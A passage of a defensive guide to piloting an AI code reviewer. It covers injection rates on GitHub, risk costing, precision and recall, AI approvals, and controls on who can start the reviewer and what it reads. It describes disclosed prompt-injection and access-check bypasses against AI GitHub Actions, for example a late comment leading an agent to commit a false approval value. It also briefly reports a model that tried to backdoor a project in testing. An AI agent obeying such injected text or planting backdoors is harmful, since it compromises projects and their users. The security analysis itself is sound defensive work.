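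Hostile text is therefore rare on GitHub as a whole, but the average is a poor guide to any one project because most repositories have no AI agent worth attacking. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 9 used the names of the target agent's own tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learned only by reading the project's workflow. Google's gemini-cli received four attacks. The first came in March, and the other three were among the next 7,328 issues and pull requests, a rate of about one in 2,400, which is more than a thousand times the average for GitHub.

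The true figures are higher, because the count leaves out instructions in plain sight, in code and in commit messages, and because the researchers' archive held only a small sample of comments. But careless counting can produce figures that are far too high. Of the posts that reached the final review, an AI classifier labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the researchers agreed with 32 of those labels. In an earlier trial that searched for suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 posts they checked were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

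In November 2026, rulestack, writing on the developer site dev.to, reported a more alarming number, 83 hidden commands in 61 repositories, and credited Radware with the finding. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) traces the same count through a report in The Register to Nakibly and Babo, who came across the posts containing these commands while researching prompt injection. The posts contained shell commands, not prompt injections. Such commands run only if a workflow copies text from a post straight into a script, and no language model has to read them. Nakibly and Babo left payloads of this kind out of their 43.

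The 83 posts therefore don't show how often an AI reviewer will meet hostile text. They are better evidence of how fast an attack can spread. Someone posted 77 of them in 43 minutes on 1 September, and all 83 came from 74 accounts, many of which the researchers believe were stolen. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases.

Automation makes such bursts easier to produce, so a project that has had no hostile pull requests for a year could receive several in an afternoon. Datadog, a monitoring company that was one of the targets, found that a single account describing itself as an AI agent had opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March 2026. In a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to put a back door into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real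 Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

### Putting a price on the risk

An expected-loss calculation multiplies how often something might happen by the loss each time it does. For the invented company, this means multiplying the number of pull requests, the share that are hostile, the share of hostile ones that succeed, and the loss from each success. The inputs below are assumptions chosen for illustration, and only the last row is calculated.

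| | Private service | Library, before hardening | Library, after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in 90 days (assumed) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share that are hostile (assumed) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Share of hostile ones that succeed (assumed) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss from each success (assumed) | $50,000 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss in 90 days | $1,000 | $40,000 | $400 |

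If 1 in 2,000 pull requests to the private service is hostile, the expected number among 200 is 0.1, with 0.02 successful attacks. At $50,000 per successful attack, the expected loss is $1,000. The same calculation for the library gives 4 hostile pull requests, 0.8 successful attacks and an expected loss of $40,000. If hardening cut the loss from each successful attack to $500, the library's expected loss would fall to $400.

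On these assumptions, the hardening is worth $39,600 every 90 days to the library but would be worth only $990 to the private service, whose expected loss would fall from $1,000 to $10. The difference is more useful than any single figure. It is the economic case for letting a pilot with trusted contributors begin before all the controls are ready, and for refusing to open the reviewer to strangers until they are. It doesn't justify leaving a publishing token within the reviewer's reach during the pilot, because removing one may take only an afternoon.

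The result depends heavily on the share of pull requests that are hostile, the input the company knows least about. At the GitHub-wide average of one in 3.3 million, the expected loss would be 61 cents. The assumed 1 in 2,000 is close to the rate at gemini-cli, a far more prominent target than a small company's private service. But that rate counts attacks by outsiders, whereas the danger to the private service comes from pasted text, and nobody seems to have measured how often pasted text is hostile. The 1 in 50 for the library is deliberately pessimistic.

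The success rate is also uncertain. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, the smallest model carried out 8 of the 43 attacks, or 19 per cent, and the other four models carried out none. That result doesn't justify entering zero for a stronger model, because a model that falls for one attack in 20 would still have an 11 per cent chance of resisting all 43, and most of the attacks were fairly crude. AI Now's researchers disguised their attack as ordinary documentation, and it worked against larger models of mid-2026. The rate depends on the attacker's effort, and an attacker who can see the tool's replies in a public repository can keep trying.

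An average also doesn't show how the losses would be distributed. The private service would have about a 98 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 2 per cent chance of losing $50,000 or more, so it would never lose the average amount of $1,000. The library would have roughly a 55 per cent chance of at least one successful attack before hardening. These estimates assume that the attacks are independent, which is wrong because an attacker who finds text that works will use it again.

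A successful attack could also cost more than $50,000. If one in 100 led to a poisoned release of the library that cost $5 million to fix, the average loss from each successful attack would almost double, to $99,500. The company would pay only part of that $5 million, since much of the cost would fall on people who installed the release. The calculation also leaves out any loss of customers' trust and any benefit from the reviewer.

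So the calculation cannot settle whether to go ahead, but it can show which assumption the decision depends on and give the company a figure to compare with what it is prepared to lose. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) describes that limit using risk appetite, the broad amount of risk an organisation will take in pursuit of its goals, and risk tolerance, how much it will bear in a particular case. If a loss of $50,000 would close the company, a 2 per cent chance of it may be too high, even if the average loss is small.

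### Who may accept the risk

NIST's *authorizing official* says that the official who accepts a risk is responsible for possible harm to individuals as well as to the organisation's operations and assets. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, which reproduces NIST's control on authorisation, adds that these officials either oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work the system supports. NIST (2018) wrote its framework for US federal agencies, but other organisations may use it voluntarily. The principle suits a firm of 12 well enough, so whoever accepts the risk there should own the assets that would be lost.

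This rule is practical because the owner of the assets knows what they are worth and has to deal with the consequences. The owner can refuse the risk, take a secret away from the job or pay for a safeguard. Someone who gains from the tool but would not bear the loss has an incentive to see the risk as small. At the invented company, this rules out Reid, who asked for the reviewer and runs the pilot. The engineer who assessed the tool should describe the risks and can advise against it, but does not own the service either. The vendor cannot accept the risk for its customer, whatever it publishes about the tool's limits.

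The head of engineering is responsible for the private service and can accept most of the seven risks, but two may need someone else's agreement. If a customer's contract restricts where the code may go, whoever is responsible for that contract decides whether to send the code to a vendor. If the runner can reach a credential for another system, that system's owner has to agree, or the company has to remove the credential.

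Owners can misjudge risks too, particularly when they are keen on faster reviews. The independent assessment helps if the head of engineering has to answer the objections in it before approving the pilot. If the head of engineering is pushing for the tool, the managing director should decide instead.

The company owns the library's repository and publishing token, but many of the assets at risk belong to the library's users, who have no say in whether an AI reviewer works near that token. NIST's control covers this case because the risk an official accepts includes risk to individuals and other organisations. The person responsible for the library's releases therefore has to count users' losses as well as the company's, which should lead to a much lower limit than the private service's.

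## Judging the reviews and deciding whether an AI approval counts

The invented company can tolerate a reviewer that misses bugs because an engineer reads and approves every change. If the tool does well, somebody will propose dropping the engineer's approval for small changes. GitHub has offered a setting that does this for its own reviewer, Copilot, since September 2026. The pilot must therefore measure how often the tool misses real defects, as well as whether its comments are worth reading.

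### What the pilot should count

Five figures cover both questions:

- precision, the share of the tool's comments that are correct
- the share acted on, meaning comments that led somebody to change the code
- recall, the share of real defects that the tool reported (the rest are missed defects)
- time to merge, from opening a pull request to merging it
- cost per review, including the time engineers spend on false alarms

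Kubernetes asks for examples of useful and useless comments at the end of a pilot. These examples help people tune the tool, but they can't show how common either kind of comment is.

Raising either precision or recall often lowers the other. A GitHub post of 30 November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), gives an example in which three AI reviewers read the same change. All three report a real bug in how long a cache keeps its data, two report a second real bug, and one reports a crash that can't happen because code elsewhere prevents it. If the tool posts every finding, it reports both bugs and its precision is 67 per cent. If it posts only findings that at least two reviewers share, it drops the false alarm and keeps both bugs, so precision and recall are both 100 per cent. If all three must agree, precision stays at 100 per cent but recall falls to 50 per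 cent. A vendor can therefore raise a tool's precision just by making it post less.

### Labelling 50 pull requests

Suppose Joanna Reid, the pilot's owner, draws 50 pull requests at random from those the company merged by 13 March. Her evaluation is due on 20 April, so bugs have at least five weeks to surface. She counts repeated comments once, which leaves 60, because GitHub warns that Copilot, for example, may repeat a comment after someone dismisses it. Two engineers separately label each comment correct or incorrect, without knowing how the author responded to it, and then settle their disagreements. Reid checks which comments led to a change in the code.

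| | Acted on | Not acted on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 33 | 27 | 60 |

Of the 60 comments, 42 were correct, a precision of 70 per cent, and authors acted on 33, or 55 per cent. They ignored 12 correct comments and followed 3 wrong ones. Reid should look closely at those three, because each may have put a new bug into working code.

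Measuring recall takes more work, because Reid also has to find defects that the tool didn't mention. She asks engineers who had no part in a change to read its original version with the tool's comments hidden. At 20 minutes each, the 50 changes take about 17 hours. The engineers find 20 defects, 10 of which the tool had reported, so its estimated recall is 50 per cent.

Measuring the tool against all known defects would overstate the share it finds, because every defect it found is on that list, while defects that nobody noticed are missing. Of the tool's 42 correct comments, 18 pointed to defects and 24 to minor improvements. The engineers alone found another 10 defects, and 2 more came to light after merging, so the tool found 18 of 30 known defects, or 60 per cent. Even 50 per cent may be too high, since the tool and the engineers probably find the same obvious bugs.

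Reid can't skip the rereading and use the original reviewers' comments as an answer key. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) tested ChatGPT on 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT raised many problems that they had not, and about 40 per cent of these were meaningful. Scoring all the extra problems as false alarms would have made ChatGPT look worse than it was.

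With a sample this small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 82 per cent, and the true recall from about 30 to 70 per cent. The sample is enough to tell a useful commenter from a useless one, but serious defects are rarer, so it gives very little evidence of how well the tool catches them. For the company to be 95 per cent confident that the tool misses fewer than one serious defect in 20, the tool would have to catch 59 in a row, and 200 pull requests are unlikely to contain that many.

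The company could add bugs from its own history. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes how LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, turned trusted reviewers' comments on its own code into repeatable tests. These tests reflect what the company's reviewers care about, but they include only problems that a person noticed.

Reid should compare median times to merge, because one change that waits three weeks can distort an average. Comparing the pilot with the previous 90 days would also pick up differences caused by holidays and deadlines. Switching the tool on for a random half of pull requests would be fairer, but would leave only about 100 AI reviews to judge. With either method, AI comments that arrive within minutes may not speed up merging much while the author still has to wait for a colleague's approval.

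### Results from companies that use AI reviewers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) is one of the most detailed accounts by a company that uses AI code review. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built a system that runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers on each change and uses another model to remove duplicate and doubtful findings. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, whereas engineers had often waited hours for a first review.

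The average review cost $1.19, and each merge request averaged 2.7 reviews because the tool ran again when engineers pushed fixes. That comes to about $3.25 per merge request, or $650 for the invented company's 200 merge requests. If Reid's sample is typical, the pilot would produce 72 false alarms, and dismissing them at five minutes each would take another six hours.

Cloudflare reports less about quality. It calls the tool's accuracy impressive but publishes neither precision nor recall. It is proudest that engineers overrode the tool on only 288 merge requests, or 0.6 per cent. This suggests that the tool rarely got in the way, but engineers had easier ways to deal with a false alarm, such as replying "won't fix", which made the tool treat the finding as resolved. The override rate also doesn't measure missed bugs, because engineers have no reason to override a tool that has missed a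 bug. Cloudflare says that the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4 per cent, but in its own data the proportion was almost 9 per cent for the code quality reviewer.

GitHub's November post gives the missing measures for Copilot's three effort levels. GitHub tested the two cheaper levels on 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside the company, and the most expensive on 30,000 reviews within GitHub and Microsoft.

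| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Recall | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Critical findings fixed by the time of merging | 59.9% | 70.0% | 76.3% |
| Median cost per review | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time per review | 3.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

Even at nearly $8 a review, Copilot missed a third of the real issues that GitHub knew about. The true share it missed is probably larger, because GitHub compares Copilot's findings with those of people and other AI agents, and there will be issues that none of them found. GitHub also sells the product and uses an AI agent to decide whether developers fixed what a comment described. A team can start with these figures when setting its expectations, but they can't replace a sample of its own reviews.

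Other published results range from 36 to 84 per cent, partly because researchers count different things. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4 per cent of CodeRabbit's reviews and rejected 56.3 per cent, mainly because the suggestions were invalid or did not fit the project's coding practices. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports that developers at Beko resolved 73.8 per cent of automated comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) estimates about 40 per cent for AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written best practices.

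Someone can resolve a comment by closing the thread without fixing anything. Acceptance also depends on the local team. In a one-week trial on two production lines, *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reported acceptance of 84 per cent for C and C++ code and 71 per cent for Java on one line, while acceptance on the other remained low.

None of these acceptance rates measures missed defects, and neither does developer satisfaction. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says that surveys and thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions helped identify problems. Such feedback can predict whether people will keep reading the comments. But Cloudflare lets its reviewer answer one light-hearted question per merge request to build rapport, which may make the tool more popular without helping it find more bugs. Reid should report the engineers' opinions separately from the defect counts rather than average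 them into one score.

Teams that use Copilot can collect some of this information automatically. People can give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment (GitHub, 2026), and GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced figures for each repository on how people handle Copilot's feedback. Engineers still have to look for the defects Copilot missed.

### What the reviewer may decide by itself

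How much precision and recall matter depends on what the tool is allowed to do. If it can only comment, it needs good precision, or engineers will stop reading its comments. It needs high recall if its approval replaces a person's, because nobody else may read the change.

| Authority | What the tool can do without a person | Most important measure | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | Nothing that affects merging | Precision | Wasted time, and engineers who read less carefully when the tool finds nothing |
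| Required check | Stop a merge | Precision | False alarms and outages that hold up sound changes |
| Approval that counts | Satisfy a rule that otherwise needs a person | Recall | Defects in changes that no second person has read |
| Automatic merging | Put a change into the main code | Recall for serious defects | Nobody has to look at the change before it takes effect |

A required check can cause a lot of delay even if it catches nearly every bug. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers asked to explain their verdicts and propose fixes accepted only 0.8 per cent of the buggy programs in a benchmark, but rejected 16 per cent of the sound ones. If the same rates applied to the invented company, and 20 of its 200 pull requests contained a bug, the check would correctly block about 20 changes and wrongly block about 29. Pull requests differ from benchmark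 programs, so the company's figures could be better or worse, but people need a quick way to override a blocking check. At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass".

The effect of an AI approval depends on how many approvals the project requires. If it requires two, one person still has to read the change. The invented company requires one, so an AI approval would replace the only reader besides the author. It would also make a stolen account more dangerous, because a thief who now needs another engineer to approve a change might need only the AI's approval.

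*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some code changes automatically. It combines fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of each change, an AI reviewer and automated tests. The AI reviewer must classify every part of a change as safe and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Changes written by bots then merge after a delay, during which a person can reject them. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The merged changes were later reversed at a third of the rate for other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

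The comparison is weaker evidence about the AI reviewer than it seems, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. As an example target for the risk model, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10 per cent of changes and catching 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if nobody reviewed anything. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and Adams and colleagues call the results observational. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible for a reduction. Their finding that changes spent 35 per cent less time waiting for and undergoing review is easier to interpret.

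RADAR is good evidence that a large company can merge carefully selected changes automatically without a visible rise in incidents. A 12-person firm has no comparable history to build a risk model from, and would be trusting the AI reviewer much more than Meta does.

### GitHub's setting and projects that keep approval with people

On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot can submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

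Every Copilot review also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, even where approvals are off. The assessment doesn't count towards merging, but an engineer who sees a favourable one before reading the code may read less carefully. A company that wants no AI approvals should switch them off for the whole organisation, because otherwise each repository's administrators may be able to allow them.

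Anthropic offers a comparable feature, in which a policy file in the repository sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve, according to Claude Code Docs' *Claude Approvals*.

Limiting AI approvals to certain paths, such as documentation, seems like a cautious way to start. The list of permitted paths should exclude files containing instructions for AI agents, which are often ordinary text files beside the documentation. It should also exclude workflow files and anything that affects publishing.

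Open edX leaves approval to people. During its pilot, participants mostly gave up on Copilot's reviews. Its guidance tells maintainers to always review Copilot's suggestions themselves before approving a change, and makes them responsible for all merged code. It also asks them to skip AI reviews of simple changes, partly to save energy. Meta, by contrast, lets AI handle simple changes so that people have time for difficult ones.

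Developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, discussed the same question in July 2026. Kopnicky (2026) had been using Claude Code to help with reviews and found most of the issues it raised legitimate, but he often found major ones it had missed. He expected fully automatic reviews to frustrate authors and wanted a person to take responsibility for each review. Simon Jakobi agreed that AI should not replace human review but proposed optional AI reviews that nobody would have to check or act on. He argued that the reviews would not reduce the load on human reviewers if the people providing them had to verify every comment. Kopnicky found that reasonable.

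Jakobi's proposal works because the reviews carry no authority. An author can ignore an unverified comment with little trouble, but an unverified approval could let a bug into the compiler.

The best argument for giving AI more authority is that human review is also imperfect and is getting scarcer. At Meta, changes per developer rose 51 per cent in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. An engineer with a long queue may approve changes after barely reading them, and a careful AI review could catch more. A company that has measured both kinds of review and found the AI at least as good therefore has a reason to let it approve routine changes. The invented company has not made that comparison, and with only about 16 pull requests a week, its engineers should be able to read them all.

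### An approval on a stranger's change

Most of the evidence for AI approval comes from work by employees. Meta's rules for changes written by people require the author to meet conditions on role, experience and responsibility for running systems, and exclude open-source code. The invented company's library would be ineligible under both rules.

A stranger trying to get a harmful change merged will also behave differently from an engineer who makes a mistake. Two 2026 papers describe tests in which determined contributors could get AI reviewers to approve vulnerable code. A measured recall of 60 per cent on colleagues' mistakes does not mean the tool would catch 60 per cent of deliberate attacks.

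Even a reviewer that nobody can manipulate would be vulnerable to repeated attempts. GitHub's November post explains that if one run has a 60 per cent chance of catching a bug, at least one of three independent runs will catch it 94 per cent of the time. That helps a team that reads all three reviews. But if the latest approval is enough to merge, an attacker needs only one run that misses the bug, and has a 78 per cent chance of getting one within three attempts. Dismissing approvals after new commits does not prevent this, because each new version can get a new review.

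The author may also be able to change what the reviewer looks for. GitHub says Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so teams can test new instructions before merging them. If a project used those reviews to approve outsiders' changes, it would need to prevent outsiders from supplying the instructions. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, which protects the rules about who must approve but does not make the model's judgement of the code more reliable.

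The company should therefore not count an AI approval of a stranger's change to the library, however well the tool scores on the private service. An engineer has to read and approve the change even if the tool finds nothing. The tool can still be useful there once the other controls are in place, because its correct warnings save the engineer time. After the pilot, the company could reconsider AI approvals for a few low-risk paths in the private service, but the head of engineering would have to accept that risk in a separate decision.

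## Controlling who can start the reviewer and what it reads

An engineer's approval can keep a stranger's bad code out of the library, but the AI reviewer has already run by then. The company therefore also has to control who can start a run and what the model reads during it. Vendors have focused mostly on who can start a run, but some of the flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026 let hostile text into runs that a trusted person had started.

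### Five gates, from strictest to loosest

The strictest common rule lets only people with write access start the reviewer. Anyone can still open a pull request, but the model doesn't read it until someone with write access requests a review. The check should look up the person's current permission for that repository on GitHub, so that it also blocks engineers who have recently left.

The next control holds an outsider's run until a maintainer approves it. GitHub (2021) introduced this requirement for first-time contributors, but that version is weak because a stranger can avoid it after getting one harmless spelling correction merged. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises public projects that supply their own runners to require approval for all external contributors. GitHub tells maintainers to inspect the changed files,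 especially workflow files, before approving a run.

GitHub's approval setting has a serious gap for an AI reviewer. It holds runs under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, which by default have no model key when the change comes from a fork. Runs under `pull_request_target` have the key but start without manual approval (The Hacker News, 2026), so a team that switches triggers to get the key loses the approval step. GitHub also holds some runs it considers suspicious, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. That may stop an attack, but a team can't rely on it without knowing which runs GitHub will find suspicious.

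A named list is looser, since Anthropic and OpenAI both let a project add the usernames of people without write access. This suits outside contributors whom the maintainers have known for years. But someone has to keep the list up to date, and a username doesn't reliably identify a person. If its owner renames or deletes the account, another person may be able to claim the old username.

A check on author association is even looser. Author association is a label that GitHub attaches to a comment or pull request to describe its author's relationship to the project. Elastic's *Security considerations* recommends this check for workflows that start from issues and comments, but the label doesn't show what access the author has. A member of the organisation may have no write access to the repository, and a collaborator may have only the triage role, which allows managing labels and issues but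 not changing code. The check should also reject the "contributor" label, since one merged commit is enough to earn it.

The last option is to let anyone start the reviewer. OpenAI's *Security* warns that strangers may then use the project's model key for their own work. Anthropic's *Security* calls its version of the setting risky and reserves it for workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) argues that even this use is unsafe, because the job still holds the model key and a hijacked agent could edit or delete other people's issues. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues used the open setting, and many projects copied it. Attackers exploited a similar configuration at Cline, an AI coding tool, on 17 February 2026.

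A week later Anthropic added a small workflow to its own repository that looks for pull requests that add or change the open setting and posts a comment asking for a security review (OctavianGuzu, 2026, *Add non-write users check workflow*). Any project could copy this workflow, and it would flag the change if an engineer loosened access just to get a stuck job running.

### Defaults in the main reviewer actions

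In mid-2026, the main reviewer actions had these defaults.

| Action | Who can start it | Apps and bots | What the vendor warns about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | People with write access | None | Bots that a project allows don't need write access |
| Anthropic's security review action | Anyone who can set off the trigger | No check | Use it only on trusted pull requests |
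| OpenAI's Codex action | People with write access | None | Text can be hostile even if a trusted person starts the run |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | Anyone who can set off the trigger | No check | Let a maintainer start reviews, and avoid forks |

The two entries without a check come from *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a comparison of several popular actions by the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz describes the omission as a design choice that leaves whoever writes the workflow to add a check, and it recommends the author-association check for those actions. *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance*, Google's advice to its users, says which workflows are safer but leaves the project to build the check.

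A team therefore can't reliably infer a tool's default from its vendor. Anthropic's two actions have different defaults for who can start them, and the lower-level component beneath the Claude Code action doesn't check permissions at all. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also connected its Claude Security product to pull requests through GitHub Actions. A team that installs it should check who can start it rather than assume it has the same restrictions as the Claude Code action.

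A project can also restrict what starts all its workflows, using rules that GitHub (2026) released in public preview. The rules list who may start workflows and which events may start them. GitHub applies the rules before a run begins, so a mistake in one workflow file can't override them. Administrators can first use a trial mode that reports what the rules would have blocked. The rules are particularly useful with actions that have no check of their own.

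### Bots that passed a check on their names

Software accounts caused several of the failures. A GitHub app is a program with its own account. Projects often want an app to start a review, for instance after it updates a dependency. When an administrator installs an app on a repository, the app gets specific permissions there. But anyone can create an app, and it can open issues and pull requests on a public repository even if nobody has installed it there.

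RyotaK found that Anthropic's permission check did not account for the difference and let through every account whose name marked it as an app, whatever its permissions. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the user was human. An outsider could therefore send text to workflows that Anthropic had designed for trusted input, and potentially take over the repository. The action's own repository ran such a workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it.

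Anthropic received the report on 12 January 2026 and fixed the check within four days by refusing apps by default. The fix stopped AI reviews in a testing project for the Linux kernel, whose developers had never listed any allowed bots and had "unknowingly relied on the bug", according to a note linked to Anthropic's *fix* (2026). They restored the reviews by naming the bots they wanted. Before the fix, the check had let in apps they had not approved, and because the reviews worked, they had no reason to look for a problem.

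Wiz found related problems in the settings that projects use to allow bots in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions. If a project allowed all bots, the actions accepted any GitHub app, including one an attacker had just created. If a project allowed one bot by name, Anthropic's action checked only the name, so an attacker could register an app under that name if it was free. Allowing Dependabot, GitHub's own tool for updating dependencies, was also unsafe because an outsider could make it appear to be the account behind an event. Checking the name could not catch this, because the account really was Dependabot.

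OpenAI had offered a single switch that exempted every app and bot from the write-access check. It responded by adding a setting that requires a project to list each bot separately, with no wildcard, and it stopped treating Dependabot as trusted. Anthropic kept the wildcard and changed its documentation to warn that allowed bots need neither write access nor installation on the repository. OpenAI's change better protects people who don't read the documentation. But a bot on OpenAI's list still skips the write-access check, so a team has to confirm that each name belongs to an app it has installed.

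An allow-list should therefore admit an account only if GitHub confirms, at the time of the run, that the account has the required permission on that repository. Listing names can narrow the group further but can't replace that check. The list should contain no wildcards, and a team should review every addition as carefully as it would a grant of write access. The list should exclude bots that act at other people's request, because checking a bot's permission doesn't reveal who prompted it.

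### Why an approved run can still read unapproved text

The gates check who starts a run but not who wrote the text the agent reads. OpenAI warns that when a trusted person starts the agent by labelling an outsider's issue, the project still has to deal with untrusted input.

A maintainer can read the text before approving a run, but the text may then change. Suppose an engineer reads a pull request to the library at 10:00 and finds nothing wrong. The author edits the description at 10:04, and the engineer requests the review at 10:05. If the workflow fetches the description when the job starts, the model reads a version the engineer never saw. The code can change in the same way, because a comment that starts a workflow identifies the pull request but not a specific commit. A workflow that fetches the latest version may therefore pick up code that arrived after the approval.

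Anthropic has closed this gap one piece at a time. An earlier change to *Claude Code Action* excluded comments and reviews edited after the trigger. The action still fetched the title when the job ran, so an outsider could change the title after a maintainer had started the run, and the new title could reach the model. A later change takes the title from GitHub's record of the triggering event instead. Anthropic probably made this change in response to John Stawinski, a security researcher who published a disclosure about the action in February 2026.

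RyotaK reported a variant in which the action accepted an issue's current text because a trusted person had written the original. Someone with a token that could edit issues could rewrite the text before the agent fetched it. Anthropic has since changed the action to ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger.

All these fixes assume that the action knows when the trigger happened, and that assumption failed too. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that the security company CodeAnt AI reported to Anthropic on 5 August 2026. It affected workflows that start when somebody adds a label to an issue. The action checked that this person had write access, then looked up when the label was added in the issue's live history to decide which comments to exclude. It used the newest matching event without checking who had created it. A collaborator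 with only the triage role could therefore move the cutoff later and let a comment written after the maintainer's approval reach a run that could edit, commit and push code.

In CodeAnt's test, a filter for hostile instructions would have helped little, because the late comment contained only a false value and no instruction to the model. The maintainer had asked the agent to copy a release-approval value from the discussion into a file. The agent copied the false value, committed the file and pushed it. When CodeAnt kept the late comment out, the agent created no file. Both results held in three out of three runs.

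Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, and CodeAnt knew of no confirmed fix by 24 August. Jha advises teams to restrict who can apply the label until they have confirmed a fix. To fix the flaw, he recommends using the original event record throughout the run. If the action must look up the event again, it should require the same person and stop if more than one event matches. The finding concerns issues, but a project that uses a label to start pull request reviews should check how its workflow determines the time of approval.

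### Approving one commit and one saved copy

Even a correct cutoff wouldn't solve the problem in the 10:05 example, because it excludes only text that arrives after the engineer triggers the review. The author edited the description before then, in the minutes after the engineer stopped reading. An approval should therefore cover exactly what the engineer read.

Git makes this easy for code because it calculates each commit's ID from the files, the message and the earlier history, so any change produces a different ID. The engineer approves a full commit ID, the workflow fetches only that commit, and the posted review identifies the commit it covers. If the author pushes again, the engineer has to approve the new version.

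Titles, descriptions and comments aren't part of a commit, so they have no such ID. The workflow has to save a copy before the engineer reads them, show the engineer that copy in raw form, and give the model the same copy. If the workflow saved the text but didn't show the engineer the saved copy, an author could submit hostile text and replace it with something harmless on the page before anyone looked. The engineer would then approve the harmless version while the model received the original.

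The model also mustn't have a tool that fetches the discussion from GitHub, or it can still read the live version. This is easy to overlook because some workflows put only the discussion's number in the prompt and leave the agent to look up the rest, as Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow did.

The saved text can also do damage before the model sees it. Owen describes 83 hidden commands, found by Radware's researchers, that relied on workflows that paste a post's text straight into a script. OpenAI advises projects to pass such text through quoted variables, so the runner never treats a title or branch name as part of a command.

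### Taking the review rules from the default branch

Many AI reviewers read coding standards, lists of folders to skip and agent settings from files in the repository, which the pull request's author can edit. OpenAI lists AGENTS.md, which holds a project's instructions for coding agents, as an untrusted input when it comes from the pull request.

OpenAI's sample workflow lets the author of a code change also change the reviewer's instructions. It fetches the code as it would stand after the merge, then reads the instructions from a file in that copy. This matters little under the ordinary trigger, because a run gets a model key only if its author already has write access. But if a team copied the same steps into a workflow that reviews code from forks, a stranger could write the reviewer's instructions without needing prompt injection.

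Google had a more severe version of the problem. Until April 2026, its Gemini CLI agent automatically trusted its working folder when it ran without a user present, and loaded configuration and environment variables from it. Google's advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208 · Github Actions · @Google/Gemini-Cli+1* (2026), has the maximum severity score of 10. Projects now have to set a variable to state that they trust the folder. Google tells projects that handle untrusted data to harden the workflow before setting it, so the variable records that someone has done this work but does not harden the workflow itself.

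The remedy is to load rules and settings only from the project's default branch, where a stranger can't change them without getting a change merged. Anthropic's Claude Code action restores its configuration from the branch that the pull request targets, which is nearly as good, but the review rules can be outdated if that is an old release branch. Before December 2025, a pull request aimed at such a branch could also run the outdated workflow stored there. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that the `pull_request_target` trigger would always use the workflow from the default branch instead.

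When the model needs the stranger's files, Anthropic advises putting the trusted version in the main working folder and the pull request in a subfolder. GitHub's safer checkout step won't always enforce this. GitHub says the step doesn't cover workflows started by a comment, or commands that fetch the code another way.

Taking the reviewer's rules from the default branch barely reduces review quality. If an engineer proposes better rules in a pull request, the reviewer will still apply the old ones to it, so the team can't try the new rules there before merging.

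### Filtering and withholding the rest

After fixing the commit and the rules, a team can still reduce how much of a stranger's text reaches the model. Each step removes text that an honest author might have included for good reason.

| What the model receives | Stranger's text that remains | Likely cost to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except hidden text | All visible text, and the code | Very small |
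| Code, title, description and maintainers' comments | The title and description, and the code | The model misses explanations that the author gave in the discussion |
| Code only | Code comments, text inside the program, file names | The model can't compare the change with its purpose |
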